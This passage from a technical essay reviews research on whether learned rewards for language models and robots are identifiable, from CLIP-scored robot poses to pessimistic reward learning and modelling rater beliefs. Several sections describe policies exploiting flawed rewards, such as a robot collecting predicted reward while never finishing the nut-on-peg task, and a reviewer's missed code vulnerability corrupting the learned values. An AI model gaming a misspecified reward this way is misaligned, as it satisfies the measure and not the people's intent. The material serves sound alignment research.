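The evidence for the claim about selection is much weaker. On the probing shifts, training on ordinary labels often selected helpfulness, accuracy or plausible human behaviour when the instruction called for something else. Reading the concept out of the network more directly helped only a little. One method averages the difference between internal activations on good and bad responses, then scores a new response by how well it matches that direction. On the 15 hardest shifts, it did better than fine-tuning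 on average, but it was close to chance or worse on six of them. Clymer and colleagues chose those 15 partly because fine-tuning did badly on them, which biases the comparison in favour of any alternative.

A more modest version of the hypothesis survives. If the base model already represents the intended concept, a few labels that distinguish it from its rivals should be enough to select it. Clymer and colleagues replaced six of the 650 training examples with examples of the target kind, which greatly changed the results on many of the shifts. In one test of sycophancy, accuracy rose sharply. A network that had to learn the concept from scratch probably couldn't improve that much from six examples.

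One exception is a reward model trained on a dataset in which the better response was always the shorter one. It still preferred short responses when a tenth of its training examples, 65 in all, showed the opposite. By the standard of identifiability, those examples ruled out a pure preference for short responses. But the model's training loss had fallen almost to zero, so it may have memorised them while still preferring short responses everywhere else.

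The modest version is still useful to a developer, because it means that a known fault may take very few examples to correct. But somebody has to notice the fault and be able to label the examples that expose it. In all these experiments, the researchers knew the right answers in advance. If people can't judge the outputs, they can't supply even the six examples.

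## Whether a text description is enough to fix a reward for robots

A person can pick out a concept that a pretrained network already represents by naming it, instead of by labeling preferences. In robotics, a developer can write one sentence describing the desired result and use a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text, to score how well the scene matches it. This takes no preference data. The network and the sentence together determine exactly one reward, so nothing remains to be identified from data. That reward can still differ from the intended one, because a description such as "a humanoid robot kneeling" leaves out many details, which the network fills in.

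### A reward from one sentence

CLIP, the model that Rocamonde and colleagues used, consists of two networks. One turns an image into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and the other turns a sentence into a vector of the same length. Training on images and their captions makes the two vectors point in similar directions when the caption belongs to the image, and in different directions when it doesn't. The reward for a state is the cosine of the angle between the vector for a picture of that state and the vector for the task sentence:

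R = (x · g) / (‖x‖ ‖g‖),

where x is the image vector and g the sentence vector. The reward is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. A policy then trains on this reward by ordinary reinforcement learning, while CLIP itself never changes.

The image vector also reflects things that have nothing to do with the task, such as the colour of the floor. To reduce their influence, Rocamonde and colleagues proposed an optional correction called goal-baseline regularisation. The developer writes a second sentence for the neutral situation, such as "a humanoid robot", which gives a baseline vector b. With all three vectors scaled to length one, let L be the straight line through b and g, and let proj_L x be the point on that line closest to x. The reward becomes

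R = 1 − ½ ‖α · proj_L x + (1 − α) · x − g‖²,

where α is a number from 0 to 1 that the developer chooses. With α = 0, this is the plain cosine reward. To see what a larger α does, split the distance between the image and the goal into a part u along the line and a part v at right angles to it. The formula then reduces to

R = 1 − ½ (u² + (1 − α)² v²).

At α = 0.5, differences off the line count a quarter as much as before, and at α = 1 they don't count at all. The correction works if the line from the baseline to the goal captures everything the task requires, and Rocamonde and colleagues note that they can't be sure it does.

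The researchers trained a simulated humanoid on eight poses with the plain reward, describing each pose with the first sentence they tried. One of them then watched 100 attempts per pose and counted each as a success if the robot held the pose for at least half the time. The robot succeeded every time at kneeling, sitting in the lotus position, standing up, raising both arms and doing the splits. It succeeded 64 per cent of the time at putting its hands on its hips, and never at crossing its arms or standing on one leg. Five poses out of eight was a strong result for 2023, given that each reward was specified with a single sentence.

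The size of the CLIP model mattered a great deal. With each of the three smaller models they tried, the robot never learned to kneel, and with the largest it always did. The reward itself had improved gradually. The team labelled images of the robot as kneeling or not kneeling and calculated, for each CLIP model,

distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2),

where ρ is the correlation between the reward and the label. The distance is 0 when the reward follows the labels perfectly and 0.71 when the two are unrelated. It fell smoothly as the models grew, and nothing in it would have told the team which model would be the first to work.

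All the labelled images came from a training run with the largest model. A policy trained with a smaller model would have reached other states, including any that the smaller model wrongly scored highly, and the sample may contain few of those. The distances may therefore understate the smaller models' errors, which could partly explain why the distances changed smoothly with model size while success changed abruptly.

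### Decisions that the sentence leaves open

The kneeling result also depended on how the simulation looked. With the simulator's original colours and camera, the robot knelt in 36 per cent of attempts. More realistic colours raised this to 91 per cent, and a better camera position raised it to 100. The robot and the sentence describing the task stayed the same. Rocamonde and colleagues suggest that CLIP gives better rewards for realistic images because they are closer to its training data. In a simpler task, driving a car up a hill, no policy succeeded until the team added textures to the car and the mountain.

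People also chose the baseline sentence and the value of α. On kneeling, the regularised reward matched the human labels better, especially for smaller CLIP models. Regularisation did not improve results on the three poses that had failed, and high values of α made them worse.

The researcher who judged the attempts used a fuller description than CLIP had. Both knees had to touch the floor, the robot couldn't be losing its balance, and arms that touched without crossing didn't count as crossed. The kneeling policy met conditions that the sentence never mentioned, so CLIP's pretraining had evidently supplied them, as the optimists would predict. The failures are harder to interpret. Rocamonde and colleagues suspect that CLIP couldn't distinguish crossed arms from ordinary standing, and that a simulated body with round feet may be unable to balance on one leg. If they are right, neither failure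 came from an ambiguous description.

Baumli and colleagues saw a steadier benefit from scale. They used CLIP-style models with 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters to reward policies in a simulated house, with goals such as finding or lifting an object. Larger models distinguished achieved goals from unachieved ones more accurately, and the policies trained with them did better on goals held out from training. The team never saw the true reward fall while the CLIP reward rose, but they checked only within their training budget, so the experiment doesn't show when overoptimisation would begin.

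Their reward was a yes or a no, and it depended on a list of alternative goals. For each image, they calculated

p(goal) = exp(similarity to the goal / τ) / sum of exp(similarity to each listed goal / τ),

and gave a reward of 1 if p exceeded a threshold. Suppose τ is 0.01 and the threshold is 0.5. If an image has a similarity of 0.30 to the goal and 0.28 to the only alternative, p is 0.88 and the policy earns the reward. If the developer adds a third goal that also has a similarity of 0.30, p falls to 0.47 and the same image earns nothing. The reward for one goal therefore depends partly on what else the developer thought to list.

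Wording also mattered in tasks that involved opening apps on an Android phone. Descriptions of the form "Screenshot of Gmail on Android" produced better policies than commands such as "Open Gmail", though a person would take both as requests for the same result. Baumli and colleagues attribute the difference to CLIP's training captions, which describe pictures and are seldom commands.

### Newer models as judges of robot videos

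CLIP matches a single image to a caption. Newer vision-language models can process a whole video and answer questions about it, which should help with tasks that unfold over time. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 of these models on 2,831 videos of 14 types of real robot. Given a video and an instruction, each model scored the outcome from 1, for no relevant change, to 5, for meeting every requirement of the task. A person had checked every reference score.

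The table gives the average error for some of the models, where 1 means a model is one level off on average. In the RoboArena part of the benchmark, people scored robots' natural successes and failures. The last two columns are for two datasets from Berkeley. MVP covers basic reaching, pushing and picking, and RPT covers picking and stacking.

| Model | Overall | RoboArena | Berkeley MVP | Berkeley RPT |
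|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.41 | 0.58 |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 1.03 | 0.85 | 1.17 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.85 | 1.23 | 1.39 | 0.40 |
| Qwen3-VL, 8 billion | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 1.39 | 0.44 |

The team made RoboReward 8B by fine-tuning the Qwen3-VL model in the fifth row on about 45,000 scored episodes. The general-purpose models all date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better. The results only partly support the argument that failures shrink with scale. In the Qwen2.5-VL family, the error fell from 1.61 at 3 billion parameters to 0.99 at 72 billion. But Qwen3-VL did no better with 30 billion parameters than with 8 billion, and GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 both did worse than GPT-5.

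GPT-5 mini's second place is somewhat suspect because the model helped create the failure examples. Public robot datasets contain mostly successes, so Lee and colleagues made failures by pairing a successful video with an instruction the robot hadn't carried out, or by cutting the video short. GPT-5 mini analysed the videos, planned the new instructions and checked the results. A person then checked them too, but saw GPT-5 mini's explanation. On RoboArena, where people gave the scores, GPT-5 mini was slightly less accurate than the much smaller Qwen3-VL.

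In the two Berkeley columns, models from the same family show similar error patterns. Five Gemini models had larger errors on MVP than on RPT, while four models from the GPT-5 series had larger errors on RPT. These datasets have only 71 and 86 test videos, so the figures are rough. Still, where a developer's reward goes wrong would seem to depend on which company's model it comes from, much as with the Llama and Gemma reward models.

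Lee and colleagues also trained a version of their smaller, 4-billion-parameter model without the artificial failures. On RoboArena it was as accurate as the full version, with an error of 0.80 compared with 0.81. On the whole benchmark its error was 1.45, compared with 0.85 for the full version and 1.03 for the base model before any of this training. This is probably because every training video outside RoboArena now had a score of 5, so the labels fitted both a reward for completing the instruction and a reward for looking like a video from one of those laboratories. Pairing the same video with different instructions separates the two. Pretraining did not make up for the missing distinction in the labels, although the base model had partly made it before this training.

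Training with more accurate reward scores made the robot succeed more often. Lee and colleagues trained a real robot arm on two tasks and tested each resulting policy 20 times. Before this training, the arm moved a toy monkey onto a towel in 5 per cent of attempts. Its success rate rose to 75 per cent after training with human rewards, 50 per cent with rewards from RoboReward 8B and 10 per cent with rewards from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5. For opening a drawer, the success rate rose from 10 per cent to 90, 80 and 45 per cent respectively.

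The Gemini model made gross errors even when the instruction was unambiguous. For "Pull the drawer out," it gave the top score to an attempt that left the drawer closed, and a 2 to one that opened it. In a third error, which could look like ambiguity, the model also misjudged what happened. The instruction was to move the toy monkey "on top of" the towel, and the model gave full marks when the gripper was still holding the monkey above it. When the researchers asked for a description of the video, the model reported that the gripper had lowered the monkey onto the towel, so a clearer instruction might not have helped.

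### Rewriting the sentence

Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, show how such errors affect a policy trained on them. They used the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL to detect, at every step, whether a simulated robot had put a nut onto a peg. The policy collected more of the predicted reward as training went on, but its true success rate stayed at zero.

On expert demonstrations of this task, the model classified as successful 5.3 per cent of the clips that ended before the nut was on the peg and 0.6 per cent of those in which it was on the peg. Even this low false alarm rate is a problem, because the reward was about nine times as frequent before success as after it, so maximising it favours policies that leave the task unfinished.

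Their remedy, Demo2Reward, leaves the model alone and rewrites the instruction. A second vision-language model receives the current instruction, a demonstration and some clips that the first model misjudged, and proposes a new wording. The search keeps the new wording if it raises

share of unfinished clips rejected + 0.01 × share of finished clips accepted.

The weight is small because the team judged that false successes do more damage than missed ones. With this weight, an instruction that makes the model reject every clip scores 1.00 out of a possible 1.01, so the team ran the search ten times per task to avoid getting stuck on such an instruction. The table gives the percentage of clips that the model judged successful, before and after the search.

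| Task | Finished, before | Finished, after | Unfinished, before | Unfinished, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can into its container | 100 | 68.8 | 26.1 | 0 |
| Nut onto a peg | 0.6 | 14.9 | 5.3 | 0 |
| Box pulled with a stick | 0 | 41.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Square nut onto a square peg | 33.3 | 6.7 | 1.4 | 0 |

False successes disappeared from the demonstrations, but nearly a third of the true successes with the can and most of those with the square nut were missed. The policies still improved, with success rates up to 40 per cent higher across four simulated tasks. On a real robot that put a lid on a pot, training with the rewritten instruction worked about as well as with a hand-made measure of success. Using a model four times as large with the original instructions brought no clear improvement.

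Some of the new instructions are odd. The wording chosen for pushing a mug under a coffee machine requires a small green dot near the spout. The dot is part of the simulated scene and wouldn't appear in a real kitchen. One wording for closing a box requires the box to be shut and also lifted off the table. Another requires a lifted box with a green dot visible on top and doesn't mention the lid. Read literally, the two box instructions describe different goals, and neither matches the original request to close the box with its cover.

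The search used only three successful demonstrations per simulated task, so every unfinished clip came from a good attempt, and none showed a robot picking up an open box. Any wording that separates late frames from early ones in those demonstrations fits, and the search tried about a thousand wordings per task. Policies trained with the different wordings still reached similar success rates, which suggests that the ambiguity did little harm in that simulation. However, another policy trained to imitate demonstrations helped them, and it may have kept them away from states where the wordings give different rewards. Gumbsch and colleagues warn that their method could overfit to the demonstrations if the visual conditions change.

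They also tried RoboReward 8B in their simulated tasks but did not get consistent success with it, perhaps because it was trained on videos of real robots.

### Rewards that depend on appearance

In *Beyond Pixels*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026) object to learned visual rewards mainly because of this kind of failure to transfer. They argue that such models memorise how the training scenes look and then misjudge scenes that mean the same but look different. In one of their tests, a robot learned to open a box using ReWiND, a visual reward model trained partly on demonstrations of the task. When the team moved the box 5 centimetres in each direction, the robot succeeded in 10 of 20 attempts, and when they moved it 10 centimetres, it never succeeded. It succeeded twice with a new camera angle and never with either of two new boxes.

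Their alternative, FLORA, replaces the pixels in the reward's input with the relative 3D motion of points tracked on the gripper and the objects. A language model writes a short program that turns this motion into a measure of progress, and a numerical search tunes the program's constants on five demonstrations. In the same box tests, with the reward unchanged, the robot succeeded in 15 to 20 of 20 attempts.

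Xu and colleagues ran an experiment that comes close to testing the trade-off between expressive and identifiable rewards. They replaced the program with a neural network that had the same input and training objective. The network tracked the progress of successful attempts slightly better, with a correlation of 0.99 against 0.97. But when they mixed in partial successes and random movements, the network's ranking of the attempts had a correlation of only 0.60 with the correct order, against 0.80 for the program. Five successes give little information about what failure looks like, and the network could fit them in more ways than the program could, because the language model's choice of structure restricted the program.

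Even with that restriction, the program still needs varied data. When the five demonstrations covered only an eighth of the usual range of positions, the program ranked attempts at familiar positions as well as before, scoring 0.89, but at new positions its score dropped from 0.92 to 0.17.

FLORA also does less than the other methods, because a separate success signal still has to define the task. It adds its measure of progress to the reward as potential-based shaping, which can't change the best policy. The shaping can slow learning when its assumptions fail. This would happen if a peg jammed and the robot had to pull it back, because the measure counts every backward step as lost progress.

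### Marking what matters

*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) makes the best case so far that text can reduce the ambiguity in a learned reward. It uses demonstrations to show the robot how to act and language to specify what matters. In the task, a robot arm carries a mug of coffee past a laptop and a person. The state has 19 components: three for the gripper's position, nine for its rotation, three each for the positions of the person and the laptop, and one for the height of the table.

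Suppose that in every demonstration the path that avoids the laptop also passes close to the person. A reward for distance from the laptop and a reward for closeness to the person then fit equally well. The user adds the instruction "Stay away from the laptop". A language model, GPT-4o, reads it together with a description of the 19 components and marks each one as relevant or irrelevant. Training then minimises

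loss = demonstration loss + λ · Σⱼ |r(s with component j changed) − r(s)|,

where the sum runs over the components marked irrelevant, each changed by a random amount, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. When training shifts the person's position at random, the reward for closeness to the person changes and incurs a penalty. The reward for distance from the laptop stays the same. The tie is gone, and no new demonstration was necessary.

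In effect, the instruction selects a smaller reward class for each request, so the developer doesn't have to choose one for all requests. The mask doesn't specify whether the robot should approach or avoid the laptop, or how strongly. That information has to come from the demonstrations and the instruction's wording, which the reward model also receives.

Hwang and colleagues tested this on simulated people who could like, dislike or ignore each of five things, such as distance from the table or the angle of the mug. That allows 3⁵ − 1 = 242 preferences, leaving out the person who ignores everything. Their reward model predicted the better of two paths up to 15 per cent more often than one that received the same instructions without the masks, and it needed up to 4.7 times fewer demonstrations. They also tried deleting the irrelevant components. This worked well with perfect masks but poorly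 with the language model's masks, probably because one wrong mark removes information that demonstrations cannot restore. With a penalty, the demonstrations can still outweigh a wrong mark.

Mask quality depended on the instruction. In the table, precision is the share of marked components that were relevant, and recall is the share of relevant components that the language model marked.

| Instruction | Precision | Recall |
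|---|---|---|
| Clear, such as "Stay away from the laptop" | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Ambiguous, such as "Stay away" | 0.53 | 0.91 |
| Ambiguous, then clarified from a demonstration | 0.71 | 0.88 |

Keeping an irrelevant component leaves some of the original ambiguity in place, while leaving out a relevant one pushes the true reward towards the edge of the class or beyond it. When the instructions were clear, the language model's only mistakes were keeping irrelevant components.

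To clarify an ambiguous instruction, another language model, GPT-5, compares the demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points. If the arm swings wide of the laptop, "Stay away" probably means "Stay away from the laptop." GPT-5's answers included the right completion 76 per cent of the time. Clarifying raised precision a lot but lowered recall slightly, perhaps because a wrong completion sometimes excludes the object the person meant.

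### Whether the ambiguity shrank or moved

Hwang and colleagues compared the language model's masks with perfect ones. Using demonstrations from a real robot arm, they had each reward model choose from a fixed set of paths, and measured how far its choice fell short of the best one. Compared with no masks, perfect masks reduced the shortfall by 59 per cent and the language model's masks reduced it by 45 per cent, about three quarters of the possible benefit. By this rough measure, the language model's masks removed most of the ambiguity that a mask could remove in this experiment, and the remaining quarter shifted to how the language model interprets the instructions.

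The experimental conditions were favourable, though. Every preference combined five named features, and each instruction described the relevant ones, so a correct mask always existed. Picking from a fixed set of paths also puts much less optimization pressure on a reward than training a policy does.

The researchers also supplied part of the interpretation by prompting the language model to consider horizontal distance for the person and the laptop, and vertical distance for the table. If the arm carries the coffee high above the laptop, the mug is directly over it horizontally but well clear of it in three dimensions. Someone who fears a spill would object to this, but someone who only fears a collision wouldn't. "Stay away from the laptop" could express either concern, and the researchers settled on the first by specifying horizontal distance in the prompt.

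A proper test would start from cases like this one, where reasonable readings of an instruction lead to different scores. Several language models from different developers would each produce a reward from the same instruction and from a few rewordings of it. The people who gave the instructions would then say which outcomes they had meant, without seeing the scores. As with pairs of responses that separate two features, the test would measure whether the rewards match these people's answers, and whether better models match them more often. If rewording an instruction changed the scores, that would show that some of the ambiguity had moved from the reward to the wording of the instruction.

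Lee and colleagues' comparison of 22 models includes half of this design, since every model scored the same videos and instructions. But their pipeline discarded videos that were too unclear to judge, and a person then removed every example whose score seemed unjustified. Filtering makes sense for measuring accuracy, but it removes many of the cases the test depends on.

Even a model that understood language perfectly would fail some of these tests. If one person says "Stay away from the laptop" because of spills and another because of collisions, no amount of pretraining on text would let a model tell the two apart. A demonstration might distinguish them if the arm happens to pass over the laptop. Otherwise the robot has to ask. Rocamonde and colleagues recommend something similar for complex tasks, where a model would discuss the task with the user before training starts.

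## Whether the remaining ambiguity matters and can be measured

A robot that can't tell whether its user fears spills or collisions can still carry the coffee safely by steering wide around the laptop, because that path scores well under both rewards. This suggests a middle position between the optimists and the sceptics, in which developers don't need to find the true reward if every reward that fits the data leads to nearly the same behaviour, or if developers know where those rewards differ and keep the policy away from those cases. Either way, they have to know how much ambiguity remains. Pretraining complicates this, because most ways of measuring the ambiguity in a language reward model start from the features of a single base model.

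### When ambiguity is harmless

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, put into a formula the criterion of Skalse and colleagues, that ambiguity is harmless when it makes no difference to the intended use. Let f(R) be the data that a reward R would generate if observation never stopped, and let g(R) be whatever the developer wants to compute from the reward, such as the best policy. The criterion is that, for any two rewards,

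f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

In the two-feature example, the same data can leave an ambiguity that is harmless for one use of the reward and harmful for another. The comparisons there determine only that the weights on accuracy and length add up to 2. If the developer uses the reward to choose between two answers, and one leads by the same amount on both features, every fitting reward prefers that answer by the same margin, so the ambiguity is harmless. But if the choice is between a long wrong answer and a short right one, the weights (2, 0) and (0, 2) lead to opposite decisions.

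Skalse and Abate also define the diameter of the ambiguity as the largest distance between two rewards that fit the same data. The diameter alone is a poor guide to harm. In the example, weights that fit the data can be arbitrarily far apart, yet they all agree in the first use.

They also prove that anything computed from a data source is at least as ambiguous as the source itself. If comparisons are too ambiguous for some purpose, no method of processing them will fix that. A base model can help only by adding information from another source.

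### Errors in directions that comparisons miss

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, work out how much a developer can trust a reward learned from a limited number of comparisons. Their reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, r(x, y) = θ · φ(x, y), the same form as a linear head on a frozen network. For each compared pair, let Δ = φ(x, y₁) − φ(x, y₂) be the difference in features. The covariance of these differences, and the measure of error that it induces, are

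Σ = average of ΔΔᵀ over the n comparisons, and ‖e‖_Σ = √(eᵀΣe).

If e is the error in the weights, ‖e‖_Σ is the typical error in the reward gap on the pairs that annotators compared. Zhu and colleagues prove that the best-fitting weights θ̂ are close to the true weights θ* by this measure. With d features, and with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖θ̂ − θ*‖_Σ ≤ C · √((d + log(1/δ)) / n),

where C depends on how large the rewards can be. Four times as many comparisons therefore halve the bound.

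However, ‖e‖_Σ can be zero when e is not. In the two-feature example, if the better answer in each pair leads by 1 on both features, then Δ is always (1, 1) and ‖e‖_Σ = |e₁ + e₂|. If the true weights are (2, 0) and base model B led to the weights (0.2, 1.8), then e is (−1.8, 1.8) and ‖e‖_Σ is zero. The bound holds, but the learned reward still gives long wrong answers higher scores than short correct ones.

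A policy that maximises the best-fitting reward can therefore fail. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four possible responses in which this policy loses at least 0.1 of reward on average, however many comparisons the reward is fitted to. Their alternative, pessimism, scores each policy by the lowest reward it would get under any weights the error bound allows, then picks the policy with the highest score. In the same problem, the pessimistic policy's loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

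The table applies both rules to the two-feature example, with unlimited comparisons and with the assumption that neither weight is negative.

| Answer | Accuracy, length | True reward | Reward from base model B | Lowest fitting reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and wrong | 0, 3 | 0 | 5.4 | 0 |
| Short and right | 1, 0 | 2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Right, ordinary length | 1, 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Short and exceptionally accurate | 2, 0 | 4 | 0.4 | 0 |

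Maximising base model B's reward selects the long wrong answer. Pessimism selects the answer of ordinary length, which is worth 2 under every reward that fits the comparisons. But it misses the best answer, worth 4, because the comparisons never showed that accuracy without length is worth anything.

That miss is what the coverage condition in the theorem is about. The bound on the pessimistic policy's loss is the bound on the weights multiplied by

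‖Σ^(−1/2) (φ* − v)‖,

where φ* is the average feature vector of the best policy's responses and v is a reference point that the developer chooses. (When Σ has no inverse, a small constant added to its diagonal gives it one.) The factor is small if the best policy differs from the reference only in ways that annotators have often compared. The reference matters because comparisons show only differences. If every response has the same value on some feature, the data can't determine that feature's weight, but no choice depends on it either. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data.

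The same matrix shows which comparisons to collect next. A developer looks for the pair of responses whose feature difference the earlier comparisons cover worst. In the example, this would be a pair that separates accuracy from length. Exact pessimism may be impractical for large networks, and Zhu and colleagues regard the usual KL penalty as a rough substitute.

### Doubt about the features

The theorem assumes that the features φ are known and that the true reward is a weighted sum of them. In a language model, φ usually comes from the pretrained network with its last layer removed, so the guarantee assumes that pretraining produced features that can express the true reward. Pessimism accounts for uncertainty about the weights but not about the features.

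Suppose a third base model represents only the sum a + l, with no separate features for accuracy and length. The comparisons determine its single weight exactly, and the learned reward, a + l, fits the data perfectly. Because no uncertainty remains, pessimism has no effect, and the long wrong answer gets the highest score, 3. The ambiguity disappeared because the reward class no longer contains the true reward.

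Even when the class contains the true reward, the base model can affect which weights count as plausible. Zhu and colleagues limit the length of the weight vector, as is usual in such proofs, and the effect of that limit depends on the scale of the features. Base model A has the features (3a, l) and base model B has (a, 3l). With a limit of 1, the weights on accuracy that fit the comparisons run from 1.07 to 2.53 for A and from −0.53 to 0.93 for B. These ranges don't overlap, and pessimism picks the exceptionally accurate answer with A and the long wrong one with B. A limit of 2 would bring the true weights into both ranges, but the comparisons would give a developer no basis for choosing it.

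Zhu and colleagues also keep the features fixed for simplicity, although developers often train the whole network.

### The largest loss that the data allow

Skalse and Abate's test gives a yes or a no. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, object that it is hard to check for all but simple problems, and that a "no" could mean a trivial loss or a disaster. They propose measuring the loss instead. The developer lists every reward that fits the data, defines the loss L(r, x) from choosing x when r is the true reward, and picks the x with the smallest worst case:

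minimise over x: the maximum of L(r, x) over all fitting rewards r.

That minimum measures how inadequate the data are for the task. If it is too high, the developer has to collect more data or accept a weaker guarantee.

In Lazzati and Metelli's demonstration, a simulated person called Alice values a ball, a square and a triangle at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The learner, which doesn't know these values, has to estimate how much more Alice would like always driving to the right along a certain road than always driving to the left. The correct answer is 0.39. After six pieces of feedback, the rewards that fit gave answers between −0.62 and 1.02. They therefore report the midpoint, 0.2, which can be wrong by at most 0.82. A learner that picked an arbitrary fitting reward could be wrong by 1.64. The range also includes zero, so the feedback doesn't settle which way of driving Alice prefers, which a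 single fitted reward would not have shown.

When the task is to plan a policy, this approach measures loss as the reward the policy gives up compared with the best policy. This makes it less cautious than pessimism. In the table of four answers, if only length counted, the long answer would be worth 6 and the answer of ordinary length would give up 4. If only accuracy counted, the long answer would also give up 4, so the two answers are equally good by this standard. A policy that can randomise does best by giving the long wrong answer 60 per cent of the time and the exceptionally accurate one 40 per cent, which limits its average loss to 2.4. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether a missed opportunity is as bad as a poor answer, which data about the reward cannot settle.

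Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm, Rob-ReL, can be used only to estimate how strongly someone prefers one policy to another. It also stores a reward for every combination of state, action and time step, which is impossible for a language model's responses. To apply the approach to a language model, a developer would have to describe responses by features, which would raise the doubt about features again.

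### A probability distribution over rewards

In *The Alignment Auditor* (2025), Bou, Patel and colleagues measure the ambiguity in a reward built on a language model. They trained a policy to avoid toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the true reward, then tried to recover that reward from pairs of texts, one from the trained policy and one from the original. The recovered reward is a weighted sum of the base model's frozen features, fitted with a Bradley–Terry model of which text in each pair is better. Their method returns a normal distribution for each weight, rather than the single value that ordinary training gives. A wide distribution means that many values of that weight fit the pairs.

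The team split the pairs into five rounds and used the result of each round as the starting belief for the next. They measured ambiguity by the log-determinant, here the sum of the logarithms of the weights' variances. With Llama-3.2-1B, it was −196 after one round of training and −897 after five sequential rounds. Accuracy on pairs was almost the same, at 76.0 and 75.2 per cent respectively.

The difference mattered when Bou and colleagues trained policies. With the reward from the first round, the policy avoided toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And". With rewards from later rounds, it wrote fluent text, and toxicity fell about as much as with the true reward. This supports the idea that ambiguity can ruin a policy even when it doesn't show up in accuracy. But the first-round reward was trained on only a fifth of the pairs, so the failure could also be ordinary overfitting.

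The log-determinant is a sum, so it falls whenever the data constrain some directions, even if others stay completely undetermined. Bou and colleagues treat its fall as direct evidence that non-identifiability is shrinking, which doesn't follow. Their approximation also treats the weights as independent of each other, which can hide an undetermined direction. Suppose the two weights in the two-feature example each start with a variance of 1, and the comparisons then supply 99 times as much information about each weight, taken alone, as the starting belief did. The exact variance of each weight is still 0.50, because the comparisons constrain only their sum, but the approximation gives 0.01.

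They also report that the reward becomes more identifiable with scale, citing a lower log-determinant for Llama-3.1-8B (−1,285). But the larger model has 4,096 features, compared with 2,048 for the smaller one. The typical remaining variance per weight is about 0.73 for the larger model and 0.65 for the smaller one, so by this measure the larger model's weights are less certain. The larger model's reward did separate toxic from harmless text better, but on a second task, judging helpfulness, accuracy rose only from 72.5 to 72.9 per cent.

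The method looks more useful as a warning system. When the team inserted irrelevant keywords into prompts, the variance of the reward distinguished the affected texts from clean ones with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.88, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The toxicity classifier's own score had an AUC of 0.55 to 0.58. The variance also had a correlation of 0.989 with how far a text's features lay from the training data, but this is less impressive than it seems because the variance of a weighted sum grows with the size of the features almost by definition.

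Bou and colleagues acknowledge that a linear reward on frozen features is restrictive, that weak features can hide structure in the task, and that they used a classifier in place of human judgement. The first two limits mean that the reported uncertainty, like the uncertainty used in pessimism, does not include doubt about the base model.

### Experts in several environments

Researchers can reduce the ambiguity by collecting data from several experts who share a reward but act in different environments or discount the future at different rates. A wrong reward that explains one expert's behaviour will usually fail to explain another's. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives an exact test for when the behaviour of such experts identifies their shared reward.

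For two experts and N states, Rolland and colleagues build a matrix with one block of rows for each action a,

[I − γ₁T₁(a), I − γ₂T₂(a)],

where T₁(a) and T₂(a) contain the transition probabilities in the two environments, γ₁ and γ₂ are the discount factors and I is the identity matrix. The experts' behaviour determines the reward up to a constant if and only if this matrix has rank 2N − 1. A developer who knows the transition probabilities can check this before collecting any demonstrations.

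The condition always fails when part of the state, like the weather, evolves unaffected by the actions or anything else. Adding ten points to the reward whenever the wind blows from the north won't change how an expert behaves, because the expert can't change the wind. The extra points are harmless for the same reason, like a constant added to the reward of every response to one prompt.

Rolland and colleagues give a test for whether ambiguity is harmless in a new environment. Every reward that fits the first two experts gives the best policy in a third environment if and only if watching an expert there would reveal nothing more about the reward. They tried this on a 400-state grid where wind pushes the agent. Four experts with different wind patterns did not identify the reward, and further experts added no information. Still, a policy trained on the recovered reward was optimal under wind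 patterns that none of the experts had faced.

An economic model of a firm's investment, also with 400 states, gave a similar result. Its states include productivity shocks that the firm can't influence. The matrix had rank 552, short of the required 799, but rewards that fitted firms facing small shocks predicted behaviour under much larger ones. When the team restricted the reward to a weighted sum of three known features (sales, existing capital and investment), two experts were enough to identify it exactly.

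This is the strongest support for the middle position, because the ambiguity was permanent but provably harmless. But the proof requires known transition probabilities, experts who optimise a shared reward, and a new environment that passes the test. The last requirement is the hardest to meet for a language model under heavy optimisation, because its developers don't know in advance what kinds of output it will produce.

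### What people believe they are rating

All these methods assume that people know what they are judging. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) drops that assumption. It describes each output with two lists of numbers, λ for the features the output has and ε for the features the person judging it believes it has. If R lists how much the person values each feature, the output's true value is λ · R, but the person's rating is ε · R.

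Suppose a reviewer rates code on four features: vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. She values a vulnerability at −5 and validity at 1. She misses a vulnerability in one valid program, so she rates it 1 when its true value is −4. Her ratings of three other programs without vulnerabilities determine the values of the other three features. A learner that detects the vulnerability and assumes her rating is correct will infer that vulnerabilities are worth exactly 0, which is wrong even though the four ratings allow no other answer.

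A learner that accurately models what she noticed would attribute the rating to validity alone. It would then have no information about how she values vulnerabilities, and even a positive value would fit. Correctly modelling her beliefs increases the ambiguity, but the learner now represents its uncertainty about that value.

Adding one more program fixes this if it contains a vulnerability that the reviewer notices. She rates it −4, and the learner recovers the value of −5 even though she still misses the first vulnerability. A learner that took both ratings at face value would estimate −2.5. Lang and Forré prove that, in general, the ambiguity disappears if the true feature list of every possible output is a weighted sum of the feature lists that the person believed she saw. People can make mistakes about some outputs, as long as they recognise each feature that matters in at least some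 outputs.

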